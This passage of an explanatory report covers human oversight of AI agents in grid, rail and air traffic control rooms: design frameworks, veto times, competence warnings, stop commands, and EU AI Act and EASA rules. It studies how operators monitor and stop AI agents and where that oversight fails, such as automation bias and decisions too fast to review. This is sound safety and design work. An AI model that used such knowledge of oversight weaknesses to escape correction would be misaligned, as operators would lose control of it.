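For example, if a line is likely to overload at two in the afternoon, the system would forecast the overload, offer plans and, if the operator rejected one, ask why. It would also raise an alert if the agent began to propose very unusual plans.

The logical view assigns these functions to components. The operator and the AI both receive data from the network and exchange information through a shared interface, while a monitoring component evaluates the AI. A regulatory officer then checks the final decision against measures of trustworthiness. An operator with five minutes to relieve a line cannot wait for this check, so it would have to be either a set of limits that engineers program in advance or a review afterwards.

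The three views let a designer trace a vague goal to a particular component and see whether that component exists. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared GridOptions with the framework and found that the tool lacked estimates of uncertainty, among other things. However, a long list of desirable functions will reveal gaps in any deliberately small tool, and it does not show which gap matters most.

### Four kinds of support for thinking

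The AI4REALNET framework also describes how AI can improve an operator's understanding of the network, the AI's abilities and limits, the effects of decisions on colleagues, and the operator's own habits. *The supportive AI framework* (Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger, 2025) argues that AI should do more than recommend, because a person who can only accept or reject advice has to judge a result that depends on more data than anyone can consider. It proposes support for the thinking that leads to a decision, which the AI4REALNET framework divides into four kinds.

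| Support | What the AI does | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Shows or explains relevant information | A grid tool shows which lines a switching plan would relieve and which it would load more heavily |
| Exploration | Lets the operator try out ideas | The operator enters a plan of their own and compares it with the tool's plans |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to think | The tool points out that a plan is new and asks whether it fits what the operator knows about the substation |
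| Mirroring | Shows the operator their own habits | A rail tool shows a dispatcher that they nearly always put express trains first |

Each kind could address a different cause of poor reliance. An explanation might reveal a bad assumption, while exploration could reveal a better plan that the tool did not offer. Only mirroring deals with the operator's errors instead of the tool's. It also requires the company to keep records of individual behaviour, which some operators may see as surveillance.

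### The checklist before construction

Organisations use the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) to assess their own AI systems against questions on subjects such as human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. AI4REALNET's researchers turned these questions into requirements for systems that did not yet exist. For instance, designers can turn a question about whether people can take back control into a requirement for a manual mode and a time limit for switching to it. This is much easier to do before a system is built than after operators have started to depend on it.

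They combine the checklist with a method from disaster management that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Suppose a grid agent gives poor advice in storms. Developers could reduce the hazard by training it on more storms, and limit exposure by restricting it to minor substations in bad weather. The grid company could reduce vulnerability by having operators practise working without it.

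Mussi and colleagues report that the early assessment produced requirements for resistance to cyberattacks and faulty data, measures of robustness during training and operation, clear notifications to operators, fallback mechanisms and a way to return to manual control. These are sensible but still too general to test, since "clear notifications" does not specify what the operator must notice or how soon. Designers also cannot foresee every fault. On the Cambrian line, for example, they had not anticipated that one fault could disable both the computer and the human check on it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues intend designers to repeat the analysis at several stages of development, which lets them add what they learn from tests.

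### Hypervision

In a conventional control room, operators watch many screens and alarms and must work out which signals belong together and what to do first. Marot and colleagues argue that this "supervise everything" approach cannot handle the growing amount of data. They propose hypervision, in which software combines the information into tasks on a single screen.

A task describes the problem, its priority and the time left to deal with it. It includes the likely cause, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. Afterwards it also records the decision. Operators can create tasks, reorder them, put them aside or pass them to a colleague.

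Marot and colleagues give an example in which an operator starts work at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible fault at about 9:00 in one area, with three remedies that would work after the fault. They also show a possible fault at about 8:30 in a second area, where the only remedy is preventive and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. An alarm system might show nothing yet, because no line is overloaded. A hypervision screen would put the second area first and show the deadline. The operator would do better to wait on the first area, because a new simulation at 8:00 shows the problem has disappeared.

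This should help operators direct their attention, but it also makes them depend on the software's choice of tasks. They can reorder the list but may not notice if something is missing. In Ohio in 2003, operators took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy, and an empty task list could mislead people in the same way. A hypervision screen therefore needs a separate indication that it is still receiving and processing data, and operators need easy access to the underlying measurements.

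Marot and colleagues suggest using the software first for routine, time-consuming tasks, so that it saves operators effort while they build trust in it. But success with routine tasks is weak evidence that the software will set the right priorities in a crisis. Mussi and colleagues describe a prototype with separate panels for the state of the network, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. The main features of the open-source package AINETUS include hypervision screens, but LF Energy, which hosts the project, lists it at the "sandbox" stage.

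### AI that helps operators keep learning

Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* that recommendations alone teach operators little and may erode their skills, just as a student who only receives the answers to mathematics problems does not learn to solve them. They base their alternative on a four-step theory of learning, in which a person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general rule from it and tries the rule out.

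They apply the four steps to noticing relevant signs, understanding them, predicting what will happen next, and deciding what to do. To help a dispatcher learn to predict bottlenecks, for example, an AI tool could work as follows:

1. It shows several ways in which the current traffic might develop.
2. Afterwards, it compares the dispatcher's prediction with what happened and asks which signs led them to expect it.
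3. It ranks the signs that most reliably predict a bottleneck within the next ten minutes.
4. It lets the dispatcher test a new approach in a simulation that cannot affect real trains.

These steps respond to Bainbridge's concern about operators who supervise a process without learning how it behaves. Hamouche and colleagues present them as ideas to develop and have not yet tested whether operators learn more. A fair test would measure how well people perform without the tool, since they might do better with it only because it does more of the work. Marot and colleagues likewise suggest evaluating an assistant partly by testing what its users have learned.

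### What controllers would hand over

Some requirements come from operators. In the CODA project, whose assistant later took over flights in a small trial in Madrid, designers held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The 13 participants from outside the research team were eight air traffic control instructors with more than 15 years' experience each, three student controllers and two engineering students. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how comments from the workshops shaped the design.

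The assistant has three modes: a manual mode that only provides information, a middle mode that needs the controller's approval, and a strongest mode that acts unless the controller vetoes it. The workshops and the project's safety rules set limits on all three:

- **What the assistant may take:** It can help with routine tasks such as a change of transponder code, but not with keeping aircraft apart. The purpose matters more than the type of instruction. The assistant may suggest a change of speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to prevent a conflict. Any aircraft in a suspected conflict stays with the controller.
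- **How much notice it gives:** Controllers considered five seconds "much too short" for a veto. They preferred 10 seconds and liked 15 even better, and wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. They also wanted to see changes of mode five or six minutes ahead.
- **How much it explains:** The display should briefly show what has changed, which flight it affects, why, what will happen next and what the controller can do. For signs of tiredness, the single word "fatigue" was enough, with details available on request.

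These limits are much more useful to an engineer than a general demand for transparency. However, they are opinions about a prototype, and most of the figures came from the final workshop, which only two experienced controllers attended. In the strongest mode, a controller who is too busy to answer also consents by default. Researchers could plant unsuitable takeovers and measure how many of them controllers stop when given 5, 10 or 15 seconds to respond.

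The designers also wrote rules for changing mode. The software rates traffic, workload and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. If *w* is the weight on the present,

score = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × predicted rating.

With equal weights, traffic that is low now but will soon be high scores 2. The assistant becomes more active when the highest of the three scores stays above a threshold for a set time. The threshold for becoming less active is lower, so that the mode does not keep changing. If the software's confidence in its estimate of the controller's mental state is too low, it cannot use the strongest mode.

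Writing the rules this precisely makes contradictions easier to find, so designers can correct them on paper before a controller encounters them. For example, because the rule uses the highest score, a high mental-state score could activate the strongest mode in light traffic. Yet Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that this score should count towards a change only when traffic or workload also indicates a need for help.

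### From "outside its competence" to a test

CODA's confidence limit suggests a way to handle a harder requirement for the grid, that "the operator can tell when the agent is outside its competence." Designers would first need to define competence. They might, for example, require that plans shown without a warning remove the overload at least 99% of the time (an invented figure).

The screen shows that a plan is expected to leave a line at 88% of its limit, with a likely range of 81% to 95%. Marot and colleagues recommend also naming the probable cause of the uncertainty, such as a poor wind forecast. The range may be too narrow in unfamiliar conditions, so the screen also shows an unfamiliarity score from 0 to 1, which measures how much the present grid differs from the situations in which developers tested the agent.

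**Alarm threshold.** The developers run the agent in 10,000 simulated situations, and its plan fails in 200 of them. They then compare three thresholds for the unfamiliarity score:

| Warn above | Failures with a warning | False warnings | Success rate without a warning | Warnings per day (40 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 200 | 98 | 98.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 160 of 200 | 490 | 99.6% | 2.6 |
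| 0.5 | 190 of 200 | 1,960 | 99.9% | 8.6 |

A threshold of 0.9 misses the 99% target. Lowering it to 0.7 adds about five false warnings for each additional failure it catches, and lowering it further to 0.5 adds 49 for each. The developers choose 0.7 unless a missed failure would do enough harm to justify 49 false warnings. Following CODA's example, they set the warning to clear only after the score has stayed below 0.6 for ten minutes. The screen also shows a warning if the score is unavailable.

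**Fallback procedure.** During a warning, the agent cannot operate any switches and the operator takes over the planning. Suppose the overload will occur at 14:00 and switching takes ten minutes, so the operator must decide by 13:50. If finding and checking a plan by hand takes 25 minutes, the warning has to appear by 13:25. For later warnings, the procedure specifies a simpler measure that engineers have already checked, such as a cut in generation. The 25-minute figure should come from timing operators who have not planned by hand for a while.

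**Test.** The developers first try the warning on new situations, including storms and maintenance outages. If it again catches 160 of 200 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 85%, so they would need more cases to show that it catches at least 80%. The 2021 alarm competition scored similar warnings, but no operator received them. In this test, operators would judge both sound and faulty plans, with and without the warning system. The system passes only if operators using it accept fewer faulty plans, still use most of the sound ones, and find a workable alternative in time.

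Some faulty plans in the test should carry no warning. At a threshold of 0.7, the warning system misses one failure in five, and operators may come to assume that any plan without a warning is sound. The testers should also disconnect the warning system to confirm that the screen shows it has stopped working.

### Burden and badly chosen roles

Each of these additions takes the operator's time. If a tool asks a 90-second question about each of 40 plans a day, the operator spends an hour answering. Questions would also come most often when the operator has the most decisions to make. Controllers in the CODA workshops did not want to lose time checking the assistant, and warned that too much detail could distract them. Marot and colleagues argue that an assistant should interrupt less and say less in tense situations. Designers can also move replays and questions to quiet periods or training,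 but operators then get less help with learning during the difficult situations that could teach them most.

A more basic objection is that a well-designed screen cannot make up for a job that people cannot do. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, argue that people are unsuited to supervising AI or taking responsibility for its recommendations. As AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot. The objection also applies to part of the AI4REALNET framework. Under autonomous control, operators direct software without seeing how it works inside, yet they must take over detailed control when it fails.

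Zinsli and colleagues, who also belong to AI4REALNET, respond with a method in which a team designs the interface only after it has found an acceptable role for the human. The team first studies how people do the work now. It then lists possible AI functions and rates the job each would leave for the human, asking whether people would still use their knowledge regularly and learn from experience. In the paper's example, an invented heating and ventilation company considers letting AI analyse its project data. The team decides against this because staff would lose the understanding they need to plan a system. For the planning itself, it chooses evaluative AI, with staff proposing the options.

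Mussi and colleagues suggest that operators of highly automated networks could act as "directors" who give AI agents goals and instructions. This is more active than watching a screen and may help operators stay alert. But a director still has to notice when an agent carries out an instruction badly, so the role only reduces the problem of supervision.

The evidence for all these methods is thin. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use their framework to find gaps in an existing tool, but they do not build a better one. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether their design improves performance, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how transparency affects workload or response time. AI4REALNET plans to test its framework in six use cases, according to CORDIS, and its 62 indicators include measures of trust and workload. To show that the framework itself helps,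 the project would also need a comparison, such as between two versions of the same grid tool, one with exploration and one without. Researchers could follow both versions for several months and count the faulty plans that operators accept.

Such a comparison should measure both network performance and the quality of the operator's job. An operator who worked out every switching plan by hand would score highly for knowledge and learning on Zinsli and colleagues' scales, even if lines stayed overloaded for longer.

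## Legal and regulatory requirements

The European Union has the most detailed rules on AI. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It applies them directly to some electricity software, but leaves railways and air traffic control mainly to their own safety laws. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified some definitions and postponed the main obligations.

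### Which date applies to which system

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the AI Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Annex I lists existing product safety laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product that one of those laws covers, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

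The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The 2028 date has much less effect than it seems to on railways and air traffic control, which appear to fall under Annex I, while electricity appears to fall under Annex III.

| System | Date in the AI Act | Source of the detailed requirements |
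|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | The AI Act itself |
| AI safety component of a train or other regulated rail product | 2 August 2028, for classification only | Rail law, once lawmakers have amended it |
| AI in air traffic control | Neither | Aviation law, once lawmakers have amended it |

Electricity tools in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one copy can keep selling identical ones. This gives companies a reason to introduce tools early and then leave them unchanged. The Omnibus does not specify when retraining a learned agent counts as a significant design change.

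### When a grid tool is high-risk

A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or is one whose failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or assistance to users. It also confirms that a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so calling a tool an efficiency aid is not enough to exclude it.

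The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the rules narrowly for infrastructure. A component would count as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the network and the company using it has been designated as critical by its government under a separate EU directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same software would not be high-risk at a company without that designation. The Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

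Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. It does not class software as high-risk if it predicts outages and warns the control room in time to switch loads, because such software is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. Yet both kinds of software analyse grid data to help an operator decide what to do. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances from the high-risk category, although it accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability.

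The European Commission excludes the outage predictor partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. Here the Commission overlooks missed warnings. A tool that fails to predict an outage could mislead operators, as the silent alarms did in Ohio. The Commission does count missed detections as malfunctions in its draft on regulated products.

Requiring an operator's approval does not by itself change a system's classification, because its purpose stays the same. Human involvement can matter indirectly, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to help few infrastructure companies, since directly protecting a network is more than a preparatory task.

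GridOptions would probably not be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it suggests plans a day ahead and protective devices would still disconnect an overloaded line. An agent that operated switches itself would be more likely to qualify as high-risk, because a wrong action could overload a line directly. Both classifications are uncertain. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and notes that its guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

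Software can count as AI without learning from data. The Omnibus lists types of AI for the bodies that assess them, including expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. A grid company therefore cannot assume that an optimiser is outside the Act.

### What high-risk status requires

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the company using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. If a switching agent performs badly in storms, for example, its provider would have to disclose this. Article 13 does not require a reason for every output, so a display of line loads with good documentation might satisfy it without explaining why the agent chose one plan over another.

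Under the current wording of Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate (European Commission, *Article 14*). The table gives examples of how a designer might apply them to a switching agent.

| What the operator must be able to do | Possible design for a switching agent |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and detect faults | A warning when the grid differs from the conditions in which developers tested the agent |
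| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice sessions that include deliberately bad plans |
| Interpret its output correctly | Line loads before and after each switching action |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | A manual mode and a command that restores the previous layout |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop command that leaves the grid in a layout engineers have checked |

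The requirement on automation bias is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into law, but it is weak. Operators must be able to remain aware of the bias, yet the 2010 review of experiments found that training does not prevent it. An operator who knows what automation bias is may still approve a bad plan when three other lines need attention.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the deployer controls much of that context, such as how many people are on shift and their other duties. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act sets no limit on their workload. The analysis also examines the difficulty of enforcing a duty of awareness. An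 inspector can much more easily check whether a company held a training course than whether its operators rely on a tool too much.

The Omnibus has also relaxed the duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies originally had to ensure that these staff knew enough about it. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Why railways and aviation follow their own laws

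Railways and aviation already had detailed safety laws, with their own authorities and approval procedures, when lawmakers wrote the AI Act. A second set of approvals could have duplicated or contradicted the first. Therefore, only the Act's classification rule and a few others, mainly about testing and amendments to other laws, apply to products under the EU's rail interoperability directive, and Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly.

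Lawmakers must take the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules for rail and aviation. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. Taking the requirements into account leaves more freedom than applying them, so rail and aviation rules on human oversight may differ from Article 14. Until those rules exist, EU countries may let companies test high-risk AI for these sectors in real conditions, under a national framework with safeguards.

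The European Commission's one example of a rail safety component is an AI system on a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. A dispatching assistant such as Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB would probably not qualify, because it decides the order of trains while separate signalling equipment keeps them apart. It might qualify if staff also relied on it when that equipment failed.

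Existing rail law also applies to AI tools for rescheduling trains. Under an EU regulation from 2013, a railway that makes a significant change to its technology, operations or organisation must assess the risks and have an independent body review the assessment. Britain kept this procedure after leaving the EU. The procedure does not mention AI, but it is useful for a rescheduling tool because it involves considering how the tool's errors would affect the rest of the railway.

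In aviation, Annex I of the AI Act covers only drones and the equipment that controls them remotely. The Act affects air traffic control through Article 108 instead, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law. The Omnibus extended that amendment to more parts of the law. Air traffic control systems therefore have no fixed compliance date in the AI Act, and their designers have to follow EASA's work.

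### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels according to how the system and its user share the work. The examples in the table are likely classifications, not EASA's own.

| Level | Division of work | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded traffic data |
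| 1 | The AI helps a person to gather or analyse information or to decide | MAHALO's advice to turn an aircraft |
| 2 | The AI and a person cooperate or collaborate, and the AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | DLR's digital controller, which instructs some of the aircraft |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system in EASA's survey that needed a controller about once a year |

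Level 1 corresponds to assistance and Level 2 includes joint control. Autonomous control under human supervision could belong to Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how much the supervisor can do in real time. A designer therefore has to describe what the supervisor does in order to determine the level.

EASA wants explanations to give users, companies and authorities enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and output. How much they need depends on the safety and operational context. This is compatible with the MAHALO researchers' advice to show less information in an urgent conflict and more during planning.

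The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first gave guidance on human-AI teaming in March 2024, in the second issue of its AI Concept Paper, which covered Level 2 systems. It published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It now advises authorities to ask how a system handles alerts, explanations, training and override, whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible under advanced automation.

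One of EASA's principles could still encourage poor oversight. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This is sensible as long as the check takes place, but people tend to check less as a tool proves reliable. The check may also not be independent. On the Cambrian line, signallers compared a printed list with a display that had failed along with the computer. An authority that accepts verification in place of qualification should therefore confirm, after months of use, that staff still verify the output and that their information comes from a separate source.

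EASA is turning its guidance into rules in two stages. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would insert the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of affected regulations includes those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. The licensing rules could determine whether supervising an AI agent counts as practice for controllers.

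In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal. Designers of air traffic tools can use them, along with the Concept Paper, to prepare for approval, but neither is legally binding yet. The Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, which AI4REALNET's researchers turned into design requirements, is also voluntary.

### Britain and the United States

The AI Act does not govern control rooms in Britain or the United States, but it applies to British and American suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU. Aviation regulators in both countries published guidance on AI in 2024. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority set out five principles, including transparency and accountability. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after approval from those that keep learning in service. It also warns against treating software as a person and assigns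 responsibility to people.

Guidance for power grids comes partly from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the American agency CISA and partners in several countries, including Britain, published joint principles for AI in industrial control systems. The principles, which are also non-binding, recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and preparing for the AI to fail.

Binding rules on operations apply whether or not a tool uses AI. North America's mandatory grid reliability standards require control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The FAA's separation minimums still apply when software suggests an instruction. Britain requires controllers to do a minimum amount of hands-on control each month, whatever tools they use. Although these rules do not define AI, they protect some of what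 human-centred design aims for, such as practised skills and visible failures.

### An agent that switches without approval

Suppose a grid company in the EU wants an agent to open and close couplers at agreed substations, and that the agent is high-risk, so Article 14 applies. An operator would watch the agent and could stop it, but would not approve each action. Swissgrid's Optimizer already activates balancing energy under similar supervision, although Switzerland is outside the EU.

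Article 14 allows this arrangement in principle. It requires effective oversight and the ability to override and stop the system, but not approval in advance. The Act explicitly requires prior confirmation when an AI system identifies a person remotely from biometric data: two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for electricity, although national grid rules or a company's own procedures may be stricter.

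The system has to stop in a safe state, so a stop button alone would not meet the requirement. For a train, the safe state is usually a standstill, but a power grid has to keep running, and an agent may be halfway through a plan when the operator presses the button. If its first action moves load onto a coupler and its second relieves that coupler, stopping between the two leaves the coupler overloaded. The designers have to decide in advance whether the stop command completes the plan, reverses it or switches the grid to another layout that engineers have checked.

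The operator also needs time to act. Suppose the agent's bad action overloads a line that can carry the extra current for 15 minutes. The operator takes three minutes to notice, four to choose a remedy and five to carry it out, which leaves three minutes to spare. If the line can carry the overload for only ten minutes, the same response comes two minutes too late. A company could reasonably call its oversight effective in the first case but not in the second. It could let the agent act alone where the operator would have time to correct an error, and require approval or an independent automatic check elsewhere.

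### Decisions faster than review

Some decisions come faster than a person can review them, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. If an agent acts every five seconds during a disturbance and an operator needs two minutes to assess each action, the operator can review at most 30 of the agent's 720 actions in an hour, or about 4%. The break-up of the European grid in 2006 was far too quick for anyone to find a stop button and decide whether to press it.

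If this legally counts as human oversight, the operator may take the blame for actions nobody could have reviewed. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that the public would blame the supervisor too.

The Act and EASA's guidance offer a partial answer. Article 14 requires people to oversee the system, but not necessarily to review every decision. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the provider can build some of them into the software. For example, the software might limit how many switching actions a grid agent can take per hour, or block any action that breaks the N-1 rule. The operator would set and adjust these limits, watch for signs that the agent was approaching them, and take over when it did.

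EASA puts more weight on evidence about the system itself. It expects the system to be tested in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions before approval, and monitored afterwards for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. Safety then depends less on one person's reactions and more on the engineers who test the system and the authority that examines their results, as it already does for protective devices on power lines.

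However, an agent that may choose among thousands of grid layouts is harder to test thoroughly than a protective relay, which has a narrow task. At least some of the built-in limits also need separate measurements or software, so that they do not share the agent's errors. Limits and testing can therefore provide workable oversight of fast decisions only if these safeguards would work without the operator's help.

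Neither Article 14 nor EASA's paper specifies how often or how quickly operators must catch a bad action. A company could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still not know whether its operators would press the button in time. Regulators could ask for the results of exercises that include mistakes operators haven't been warned about. If operators missed most of them, the company would have to slow the agent down, restrict what it may do, or show that independent safeguards stop the errors that people miss.
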